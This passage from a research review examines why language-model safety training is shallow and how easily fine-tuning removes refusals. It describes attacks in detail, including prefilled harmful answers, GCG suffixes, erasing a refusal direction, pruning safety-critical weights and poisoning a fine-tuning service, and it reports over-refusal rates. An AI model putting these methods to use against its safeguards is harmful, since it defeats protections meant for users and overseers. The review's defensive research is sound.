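*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern to next-token prediction. According to the paper, early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive updates from many terms of the loss, while a token near the end contributes only to its own prediction. The paper argues that SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback all share this imbalance.

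*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation. Autoregressive consistency is their term for a language model's tendency to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. SFT raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 as the first token of a reply to a harmful request, 1 − p is 0.98. Once the reply reads "I cannot fulfill your", the model might give "request" a probability of 0.99 without any safety training, and 1 − p is then 0.01.

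Lyu and colleagues derive a theorem from this. Suppose that for any small number ε, there is a position after which the base model gives every correct next token a probability above 1 − ε. Then a fixed number of SFT or DPO training steps will leave the later predictions close to the base model's, if the learning rate is low enough and the model's outputs change smoothly with its parameters.

Real models only partly satisfy the assumption. The researchers measured the probabilities that two Llama base models gave to successive tokens of refusals and harmful answers to 256 requests. The probabilities rose sharply over the first few tokens and then leveled off, but the researchers argue only that values around 0.5 are high for ordinary language, which is well short of 1. With ε at 0.5, the theorem's limit on the model's sensitivity at later tokens is no tighter than one that holds for every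 language model. The measurements therefore support the idea that later tokens tend to receive weaker updates, but the theorem doesn't prove that this effect is strong enough to explain shallow alignment.

DPO can have the same problem, even when the rejected response in a pair is a full harmful answer and training lowers the probability of its later tokens too. DPO's updates on the whole pair shrink as training widens the gap in probability between the two responses, so if the first few tokens open a wide gap, the later ones receive little further training.

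These studies suggest that adding more examples of the same form may not make safety training affect more output tokens. A thousand more refusals that begin with "I cannot" mostly teach the model to begin that way. This is an inference, since none of the studies varied the number of ordinary refusals and measured how many tokens were affected at each size. A larger dataset might still affect later tokens if it happened to include conversations in which a refusal comes late.

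Llama 2 Chat is indirect evidence for this. It was trained on roughly 100,000 safety examples, but it continued more than half of the harmful answers that Qi and colleagues started for it.

### Training on replies that begin badly

Qi and colleagues propose adding the missing case to the data. Each of their recovery examples consists of a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and a refusal that interrupts it. The model learns to produce the refusal given the request and the partial answer. Neither human annotators nor the model's own sampling would be likely to produce such text, because it changes direction mid-sentence.

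They built 256 such examples and used them to train Llama 2 Chat further. Half the time, the refusal came straight after the request, as in an ordinary example. Otherwise it came after a random number of tokens of the harmful answer, from 1 to 100. To preserve the model's usefulness, they mixed in harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier answers. The table shows ASR before and after this training. GCG is the attack that adds an optimised string to the request. The last two rows are for the most harmful of many answers sampled under different settings.

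| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer started, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer started, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Answer started, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Answer started, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Many samples, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Many samples, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

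The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens. Ordinary abilities hardly changed. The model's score went from 46.3% to 46.6% on the MMLU knowledge test and from 25.5% to 25.2% on school mathematics, while its win rate in a comparison of helpful answers fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model recovered best in the test that most resembled its training data. GCG, which changes the request rather than supplying the reply, still succeeded almost a fifth of the time.

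These results don't show whether the form of the examples mattered, since any extra safety training might have helped. Lyu and colleagues compared two forms by training copies of Llama 2 Chat on the same 256 harmful requests, using either ordinary refusals or refusals that followed 50 tokens of a harmful answer. They tested each copy both by starting it partway into a harmful answer and by placing a harmful passage at a random point in a refusal. The table gives ASR for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

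| Training examples | Answer started, 25 tokens | Answer started, 100 tokens | Refusal interrupted, 25 tokens | Refusal interrupted, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from within a refusal | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Changing the form of the reply, while keeping the requests and the number of examples the same, cut the attack success rate from 75.3% to 3.8% in the easiest case. This is strong evidence that the form of safety data can matter more than the amount. It doesn't show how well ten or a hundred times as many ordinary refusals would have worked.

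In the interrupted-refusal test, a short harmful passage was usually enough to make the model stop refusing, even though its reply had started safely and it may already have refused at length. Lyu and colleagues conclude that making safety deeper is not enough and that models must learn to recover at any point in a reply. Their training method, shown in the last row, tries 32 random points in each refusal, finds the one where the model is most likely to continue the harmful passage, and trains it to return to refusing from there.

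They also say that training on harmful starts transfers poorly to interrupted refusals. That seems too harsh, because this training cut ASR on interrupted refusals by 60% to 76%. Their own method isn't better on every test. With Gemma 2, when an answer had already been started, ASR was 13.8% to 29.2% after their method and 7.1% to 22.6% after ordinary recovery training.

### Protecting the first five tokens

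If later training removes refusals mainly by changing the first few tokens, holding those tokens in place should preserve them. Qi and colleagues tested this with a modified loss for fine-tuning:

−Σ_t (2/β_t) log σ( β_t log [ p(y_t | x, y_<t) / p_aligned(y_t | x, y_<t) ] )

The sum runs over the positions t in an example's answer. The model being trained gives the next token a probability p, and a frozen copy of the safety-trained model gives it p_aligned. σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and the constant β_t sets how strongly the loss resists change at position t.

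The effect is easiest to see in the updates. Each token's update is the ordinary SFT update multiplied by a weight:

w_t = 2σ( −β_t log [ p / p_aligned ] )

At the start of training, the two models are identical and every weight is 1. If training then raises a token's probability tenfold, a β_t of 2 lowers the weight to 0.02, and further change at that token almost stops. With a β_t of 0.1, the weight is still 0.89. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest, so that the model could keep learning its new task from those later tokens.

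The training also began with ten steps at a reduced learning rate, because the constraint has no effect until the model has started to change. Qi and colleagues tested this slow start on its own and also fine-tuned the model that had learned from recovery examples. The table shows all these results as ASR on plain harmful requests after each kind of later training. The original model's ASR was 1.5%.

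| Later training data | Original model, ordinary SFT | Original model, slow start only | Original model, slow start and constraint | Recovery-trained model, ordinary SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 4.6% | 55.2% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% |

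With harmful data, the constraint made a very large difference and the slow start alone made none. Applying the weak setting (0.1) to every token left ASR at 86.2%, so the weak setting needed the extra protection for the first five tokens. Applying the strong setting (2) to every token cut ASR to 0.5% but made the model worse at learning new tasks. It still learned much of the database and summary tasks, but after training on mathematics it solved only 2.1% of the problems, compared with 37.4% when the constraint mainly protected the opening and 41.7% after ordinary SFT. These comparisons are the paper's best evidence that changes in the first few tokens cause the loss of refusals rather than merely accompany it.

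On the harmless datasets, by contrast, the slow start accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and adding the constraint lowered ASR by less than a point in most cases. A customer's ordinary training data may therefore do much of its damage through a few oversized first updates, which a developer can avoid without a new loss function.

The constraint also protects a model only if whoever fine-tunes the model chooses to apply it. A company that fine-tunes its own models for customers could apply it, but can't impose it on people who have downloaded the model.

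The last column gives direct evidence on whether better safety data make safety last longer. After harmful fine-tuning, the recovery-trained model was considerably safer than the original but still gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests. After benign fine-tuning, it lost little or no safety on plain requests. The published version of the paper calls the overall gain in durability slight.

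A later experiment suggests that the deeper part of the protection is much more fragile. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) took a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that had received recovery training and fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions. Given the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer, the model refused to continue 90% of the time before this fine-tuning, but only 10% of the time after 50 steps of it. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Qi's team measured refusals of plain requests, while Zhang's team measured recovery partway through an answer. The models and datasets also differ. A developer who tested only plain requests after benign fine-tuning could therefore fail to notice that the model had lost what the recovery examples added.

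### How far into an answer models register harm

Zhang and colleagues tested newer models than Qi's team had and used much longer harmful openings, up to 2,500 tokens. With 25 tokens supplied, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly but was less than 25% after 100 tokens. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Zhang and colleagues searched the 50 tokens after the opening for refusal phrases, so an answer that became harmless without such a phrase would count as a failure to refuse.

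Recovery training helped at these depths, but its effect faded. After 500 tokens, the recovery-trained Gemma 2 refused 47% to 61% of the harmful requests in each of four sets, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model.

In chat models, a special marker starts each of the model's turns. Zhang and colleagues inserted this marker partway through a reply and read the model's internal state there. From that state, a simple classifier trained on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations could tell whether the reply was harmful with more than 99.5% accuracy. It was less accurate when it used the state at the reply's last token. The classifier caught nearly all harmful answers of up to 2,500 tokens.

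A classifier with that much training data could be detecting knowledge of harmful topics that the model gained in pretraining, so its accuracy doesn't show that safety training affects tokens late in an answer. A second test gives stronger evidence because it needed no classifier. When the researchers inserted the marker and let the model continue, it often began to refuse by itself. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, inserting the marker raised the original Gemma 2's refusal rate from at most 1.3% to between 79% and 94%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time at the same point.

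Safety training seems to tie refusal to the start of a turn, so the behaviour is shallow, but the information needed to refuse remains available much later. That information also outlasted refusal in further training. After 1,000 steps of benign fine-tuning, the classifier still caught more than 99% of harmful answers 100 tokens in. After harmful fine-tuning, it caught about 90% in Gemma 2 and nearly all in Llama 2. A company that runs its own model could use such a classifier to stop harmful replies midway, but anyone running a downloaded copy could leave the classifier out.

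### Moving the decision away from the opening phrase

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, accept that a short span controls the rest of a reply and try to use that span better. Their model first writes a brief assessment of what the user wants, then a label such as "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply. They train it by reinforcement learning on conversations in which an attacker works toward a harmful request over several turns. In one version, the reward depends only on whether the final label is right and whether a reply follows it.

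On five tests of such conversations, that version raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 46.1% to 93.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Over-refusal on XSTest also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

Ma and colleagues measured the per-token KL divergence between the trained model and an untrained copy with the same instructions. The divergence was spread over the positions that the assessment normally occupies, peaked near the label's usual position, and then faded. They conclude that training had moved the safety-relevant change from an opening phrase to the assessment and the decision. Their evidence for this is indirect. To compare the models on identical text, they used replies from the original model, which contain no assessment or label. They therefore measured how much the two models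 differ at those positions in an ordinary reply, not while assessing a request. The result also applies only to this method, so it doesn't show that ordinary safety training has become deeper since 2024.

Their experiments on the label are more direct. When they forced the untrained model to write "refuse", all of its replies were safe, much as a refusal phrase had made Qi's base models safe. Forcing "comply" made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained ones stayed far safer, so training had changed more than the choice of label. They then forced the "refuse" label and supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply after it. Even with the label in place, the trained Llama resisted well at first but weakened as the supplied text got longer, and the trained Qwen did only slightly better than its untrained copy.

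### Reasoning models

Qi and colleagues studied Llama 2 and Gemma, which answer without writing out their reasoning first. A reasoning model may produce hundreds of tokens before its answer, so the tokens that determine whether it refuses could come long after the start of its output.

Some reasoning models also usually carry on with a harmful answer once it has begun. Zhang and colleagues found this in gpt-oss and in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In the DeepSeek model, inserting the marker restored refusals less reliably than in better-aligned models, though the classifier still detected nearly all the harmful answers. Starting a model partway through an answer may skip the reasoning that would normally come first, in which case the test provides little evidence about how well that reasoning protects the model.

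The KL curve has not been tested on models that reason before they answer. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen 3 with its built-in reasoning switched on but switched it off to measure the divergence. Neither team measured how safety training changes the reasoning token by token, so it is unclear whether the training mainly affects the first few tokens in these models.

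## How later training removes refusals and why little is needed

Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmful examples or fewer can remove most of a model's refusals, and fine-tuning on harmless data can remove some by accident. Early in fine-tuning, the largest changes are in the first few tokens of a reply. Refusing seems to depend on a small part of the model's computation, which later training can disconnect without damaging much else.

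### Harmful and benign fine-tuning

A lot of later work builds on the experiments that Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples for five passes. They also ran single passes through three harmless datasets, Alpaca and Dolly (general instructions) and LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images). The table shows the share of HEx-PHI requests that got a harmful answer, meaning one that GPT-4 scored 5 out of 5, before and after fine-tuning.

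| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 Chat, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | – | 0% → 18.8% |

Training Llama 2 on ten harmful examples took only five steps, and the GPT-3.5 Turbo run cost less than $0.20. Training on the harmless datasets also weakened refusals in every case, though less. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently weakened more than others. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety data may have covered those topics less well, though a bias in the pretraining text could have the same effect.

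Newer open models are no more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, on 300 harmful examples. The attack success rate (ASR) on cybersecurity requests then reached 97% to 98%. In a separate test on the Qwen model, 300 general harmful examples weakened refusals of malicious coding requests more than 300 examples about code did. Harmful compliance therefore generalizes across topics, as refusals do.

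The amount of harmful data still matters when it makes up only part of the training set. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports fine-tuning on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. The share of harmful answers was 16.2% with a set of 1,000 examples, 38.7% with 1,500, 55.7% with 2,000 and 63.2% with 2,500. Extra training steps could explain part of the rise.

Results from training on harmless data vary much more between studies. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 Chat on Dolly for 3,000 steps, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.8% to 82.7%. But in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured an attack success rate of 94% for the same model after training it on only 100 Alpaca examples. Qi's team measured 16.1% after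 a full pass through Alpaca. Scoring probably explains much of this gap, since Wei's team counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, however harmless or useless it was.

Harmless data probably damage safety partly because they differ from what the model would have written. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 answer the questions in the Dolly and Alpaca datasets, then trained it on its own answers. It gave far fewer harmful answers than copies trained on the original answers. The paper describes the model as instruction-tuned but links to the base version. If it was the base version, the experiment mostly shows a model learning to follow instructions rather than losing its refusals.

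Companies that fine-tune models for customers can add their own safeguards. When Fraser's team fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the same harmless datasets through OpenAI's service, the model became less harmful, so the 2023 figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo may no longer describe what customers get. But Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that OpenAI's checks blocked some harmful fine-tuning but let through a set of 5,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. After training on that set, GPT-4o's refusal rate under a known jailbreak fell from 94% to 4%.

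### Why the two amounts are hard to compare

Meta trained Llama 2 Chat on roughly 100,000 safety examples, and later training on 100 harmful examples undid most of the effect. The implied ratio of a thousand to one is misleading in several ways.

Most of those 100,000 examples were probably not needed to teach the behaviour that the harmful examples removed. In the experiments that varied the amount of safety data, 500 to 1,000 examples were often enough to make a model refuse most plain requests. The rest may help with rare cases and disguised attacks, but the tests after harmful fine-tuning used plain requests. For refusing plain requests alone, the ratio of safety examples to harmful ones may be closer to ten to one.

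Examples also differ in how much they change a model. Supervised fine-tuning has the largest effect on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so a harmful answer changes a chat model much more than another refusal does. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made training on Alpaca more damaging to safety. More passes through the data did not always raise the share of harmful answers, perhaps because the quality of the models' answers fell.

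Safety training also has to teach a model to refuse some requests and answer others that look similar, while harmful fine-tuning only has to teach it to answer everything, and the model already knows how to answer. A fairer comparison would count the examples needed to make a model refuse everything, which is also a simple rule.

Finally, harmful fine-tuning needs few examples partly because it comes after the safety training. When Qi's team mixed 100 refusals with the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 23.0% of requests instead of 91.8%. That is still far above the original 1.8%, but 100 refusals could not have lowered the rate this much if each were a thousand times weaker than a harmful example.

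When safety training comes last, a single example can be enough to restore refusals. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples raised the attack success rate of three models from 1.5%, 23.6% and 12.1% to about 99%. Further training on one safety example lowered it to 0%, 16.4% and 10.3%. These results suggest that a model can already both refuse and comply, and that a little training is enough to switch it either way. Comparing the number of examples would be misleading, because the same reasoning that makes 100 harmful examples worth 100,000 refusals would make one refusal worth more than 500 harmful examples.

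### A direction for refusal

Research on models' internals helps explain why the switch is so easy. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a list of numbers (4,096 in the smallest Llama 2) that represents what the model has computed so far. Researchers can treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, where a direction is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers.

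Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged its internal states for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

If each state had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones, r would be (4, 0), because only the first number differs between the two averages. In real models, the researchers computed many candidates for r, from different layers and token positions, and kept the one with the strongest effect on refusals.

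"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports experiments on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding a particular direction to a model's internal states made it refuse harmless requests. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, one model replied that the information could be dangerous. When the same direction was erased, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests but otherwise worked much as before. Because changing the direction could both cause and prevent refusals, these results are stronger evidence that it controls refusal than a correlation would be.

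However, one direction is not the whole mechanism, because Llama 2 models could still refuse without it when prompted to. With the direction erased, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its standard system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%.

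Later work also found more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacked an ability or enough information. Each had its own direction, although they shared a common core. Some components of refusal remained after the researchers erased a direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes similar results from 2025, in which families of directions could control refusal.

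Finding a useful direction takes very little data. Abu Shairah and colleagues used the same subtraction to find a direction, then strengthened refusals by permanently adjusting a model's weights to shift its internal states along it. With a direction from a single pair of examples, one harmful and one harmless, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 refused 99.1% of 550 harmful requests, up from 89.8%. Using more pairs did not steadily improve the refusal rate, which was 96.5% with ten pairs, 99.5% with 50 and 98.6% with 100.

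This doesn't mean two examples can replace a safety dataset, because earlier safety training had already taught the model to refuse nine requests in ten. The pair only helped to locate what the model had learned. The method also uses a separate set of harmful and harmless prompts to choose the best layer, so it needs more than two examples. Even with 50 pairs, disguised requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark succeeded 61.5% of the time, down from 93.7%.

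### A small part of the weights

Wei's team estimated that about 3% of a model's weights are critical to safety. They studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, and scored every weight by how much it mattered for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions. They then removed weights that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for following ordinary instructions. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate (ASR) from zero to over 90%.

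They also divided each weight matrix, a large table of parameters, into simple components called ranks. Again, a small share was enough, about 2.5% of the ranks, or fewer than 100 out of 4,096. The damage to other abilities varied. At the highest ASRs, average accuracy on six general tests could fall from 58% to just above 50%, but one smaller change raised ASR on plain requests to 71% and left accuracy at 58%.

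To test whether fine-tuning removes refusals by overwriting these weights, Wei and colleagues froze the ones that mattered most for safety while training the model on Alpaca. With 67% of all weights frozen, training on ten examples raised ASR to 23%, compared with 53% when nothing was frozen. With 100 examples, freezing hardly helped (89% compared with 94%), so changing the remaining third of the weights was enough to change the behaviour.

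Fine-tuning may therefore create a new route around the refusal mechanism instead of destroying it. In Li and Kim's experiments, however, freezing units reduced the loss of safety, so the outcome may depend on which units a developer freezes and how much training follows. The small size of the safety-critical region shows that refusals are easy to separate from other abilities, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning removes refusals by changing that region.

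### Harmful requests stay recognisable

A model that has lost its refusals might no longer recognise harmful requests, or it might recognise them and answer anyway. Tian and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's internal states, without changing the model. Their probes used logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

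They trained the probes on 300 harmful and 300 harmless cybersecurity requests, using the model's internal state at the last token of each request. In each of five rounds, they held out a fifth of the requests from training and tested the probe on those. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

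After harmful fine-tuning, AUC in the later layers stayed above 0.97 for all three models, even though their ASR had reached 97% to 98%. The curves for the original and fine-tuned models nearly overlapped. The fine-tuned models still contained the information needed to recognise the requests, but it no longer led to refusals.

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not prove the old safety mechanism survived intact, because they trained separate probes for the original and fine-tuned models, and the new probe could be using different information from the old one. The result also does not show that the model itself uses the information the new probe detects. That information may come from pretraining, as with the classifier that Zhang's team trained.

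In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) identified a group of directions associated with refusal in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and tracked them while the model trained on ten harmful examples. Harmful requests activated the original directions less and less, and the directions recalculated from the fine-tuned model had shifted too. ASR rose at the same time, although that alone doesn't prove the shift caused the rise.

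These results are compatible if recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. *Minionese* cites 2025 research that found separate directions for the two, and reports that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) extends this idea to benign fine-tuning, arguing that such training disrupts how information reaches the model's output. This would explain why refusals disappear quickly and can also return quickly.

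Strengthening a model's refusal direction restores refusals more in some cases than in others. Abu Shairah's team also worked with Dolphin models, whose makers had trained them to ignore safety rules. The researchers found a refusal direction by using a system prompt that told the models to refuse harmful requests. After they strengthened that direction and removed the prompt, a 3-billion-parameter model refused 86% of harmful requests, up from 50%. But in the Llama 2 model that had been fine-tuned on Dolly, strengthening the direction raised refusals only from 82.7% to 85.5%. Strengthening it before the fine-tuning kept refusals at 98.6%.

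### Larger models learn harmful behaviour faster

Bowen and colleagues measured how susceptibility changes with size in 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful, and went through them five times. The researchers then scored its answers to 50 harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how willing and useful they were, and subtracted its score before training. They fitted the equation

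increase in harmfulness = α + β log N

where N is the number of parameters. The estimate also allowed for differences between families and in the share of harmful data. After five passes, β was 0.063, with a standard error of 0.020. If the logarithm is the natural one, a model ten times larger would gain about 0.15 more on the 0-to-1 scale, with a plausible range of about 0.05 to 0.24.

The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, with larger versions less susceptible. Its smallest version was more vulnerable than other models of similar size, so the trend may reflect that model's weakness rather than any unusual strength in the larger ones. Bowen's team also suggests that the trend might arise because Google trained the family by having models learn from another model's outputs.

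The general trend has at least two possible explanations. Larger models may learn everything from fewer examples, or their refusals in particular may be easier to remove. One of Bowen's other experiments favours the first explanation, because larger models also learned a political slant faster from a small share of biased news articles, and learning that slant does not depend mainly on removing refusals. If the first explanation is right, larger models should also need fewer safety examples, just as Canale found they needed fewer examples to correct false answers. The amounts of data needed to add and to remove refusals could then both shrink as models grow.

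### How much the results vary

Two fine-tuning runs can give different results even with the same model, data and settings. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model five times on each of two datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. They tested each version on 440 harmful requests. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but by varying amounts. After four passes through Dolly, one Llama run complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%.

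Part of this variation comes from the test itself. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. When Fraser's team repeated the test on a single model, the score varied between attempts, generally more after fine-tuning than before. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports similar variation in models without further fine-tuning. Across five repetitions of a test with 100 attack prompts, the standard deviation of the safety score was as high as 4.8 percentage points.

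This noise makes it hard to tell whether the effects of one safety dataset last longer than those of another. A range of nine points across five runs implies a standard deviation of about four points. Suppose a researcher trains one model on 1,000 safety examples and another on 10,000, then fine-tunes each once on Dolly. A difference of up to about 11 points in their final scores could easily be due to chance. With five runs for each model, the researcher could detect a difference of about six points. Many experiments will be less noisy, because nine points was the widest range Fraser and her colleagues observed.

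A rise in harmful answers from 0.3% to 80% is far too large to be noise. The differences between models trained on more and less safety data are often much smaller, so a single run of each is not enough to establish them.

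## Whether more safety data resists later training

To test whether more safety data makes safety last, researchers must vary the amount and then give every version of the model the same later training. Few have done this, and their results conflict. In one set of experiments, models trained on more safe examples lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. In another, the model trained on the most safety data kept far more of its safety than the one trained on the least. The outcome seems to depend largely on whether the later data oppose the safety data or are merely unrelated to them.

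### A theorem about elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use "elasticity" for a model's tendency to return to what it learned in pretraining. It consists of resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, a post-trained model's fast return towards that behaviour when trained in the opposite direction.

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since text that a model predicts well takes few bits to encode. A model that compresses several datasets has to trade off how well it compresses each one, and larger datasets carry more weight in that tradeoff.

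Call the pretraining text D₁, the safety data D₂ and the later training data D₃, and write |D| for the size of a dataset. The measures γ₁ and γ₂ describe how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂. The theorem states how they change as later data are added:

dγ₂/dl = Θ( k · dγ₁/dl ), with k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|

The symbol Θ means the two sides match up to a constant factor, so the model's fit to the safety data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where stiffness corresponds to the amount of data. The same force stretches the softer spring further.

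For real models, k is very large. Olmo 3 had up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the SFT stage of its Think version had 89,642 safety prompts. If each prompt and its answer totaled 200 tokens, the safety data would be about 18 million tokens and k would be about 330,000. Doubling the safety data would only lower k to about 165,000. To reach a k of 1,000, the developer would need 5.9 billion tokens of safety data.

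The proof assumes that the three datasets are statistically independent and that the probabilities of the texts in each follow the same heavy-tailed curve, a Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues name this second assumption as the main limitation of their theory. The proof also assumes that the pretraining set is much larger than the safety set, and the safety set much larger than the later data. The theorem describes a model that trains on all three datasets together. In practice, the model trains on the later data last, when it is no longer training on the safety data, and that difference matters a great deal for durability.

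### What the theorem implies about larger safety sets

The comparison with springs suggests that a larger safety set would be stiffer and would lose less. The formulas in the paper's appendix don't bear this out. For large k they give

dγ₂/dl ≈ C / k

where C is a constant. Because l counts the later data in units of the safety set, the change per later token is C / (k |D₂|), and k |D₂| is simply |D₁|. The size of the safety set cancels out. Doubling the safety data does halve k, but only because the same later data then disturb the model's fit to the pretraining text twice as much. The fit to the safety data changes as fast as before.

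The direction of the change is also a problem. The paper defines γ as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher γ means better compression. According to the theorem, γ₁ and γ₂ both rise as later data are added. By the paper's definition this rise is an improvement, but Ji and colleagues interpret it as damage. An improvement would make some sense for γ₂, because data unrelated to the safety set mostly dilute the pretraining text that dominates the mix, but that result has little to do with a customer's fine-tuning, let alone with harmful data. The theorem is therefore a poor basis for predicting what happens to refusals, and the experiments have to be judged without its support.

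### More safe examples and a faster fall

In a first experiment, on resistance, Ji and colleagues trained three Llama base models by SFT and saved each at three points during training. They had the saved versions answer a set of test prompts, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. The loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when later versions were trained on earlier answers, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721). They conclude that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. But the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the earlier versions may just have written more predictable text.

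The rebound experiment bears more directly on the amount of safety data. Ji and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) on BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labeled safe or unsafe. They trained each copy first on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe examples, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They used another model to score the safety of the trained models' answers, and averaged the scores.

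Models trained on more safe examples started with better scores than models trained on fewer, but their scores fell faster over the first few unsafe examples and ended up worse. After those first few examples, the decline slowed and nearly stopped. Starting higher could explain why their scores fell further, but not why they ended up below those of the other models.

The same thing happened when the models learned to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, and when they learned in the opposite order, so the effect is not limited to safety. The models also rebounded when the researchers used DPO instead of SFT to reverse the review training.

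Rebound was stronger in larger models across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was also stronger in versions of TinyLlama, a small model, pretrained on more tokens (2, 2.5 or 3 trillion). The size result agrees with Bowen's finding that larger models pick up harmful behaviour faster. The pretraining result doesn't follow from the theorem, whose formula C / |D₁| gets smaller as pretraining grows. A simpler explanation is that more capable models learn everything faster, including unsafe answers.

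The models with ten times as many safe examples presumably also trained for more steps, as in most experiments that vary the amount of data. Some of these runs also fall well outside the theorem's conditions, because the theorem assumes a small disturbance and these models trained on 2,000 unsafe examples after 1,000 safe ones.

### Rebound and driving forces

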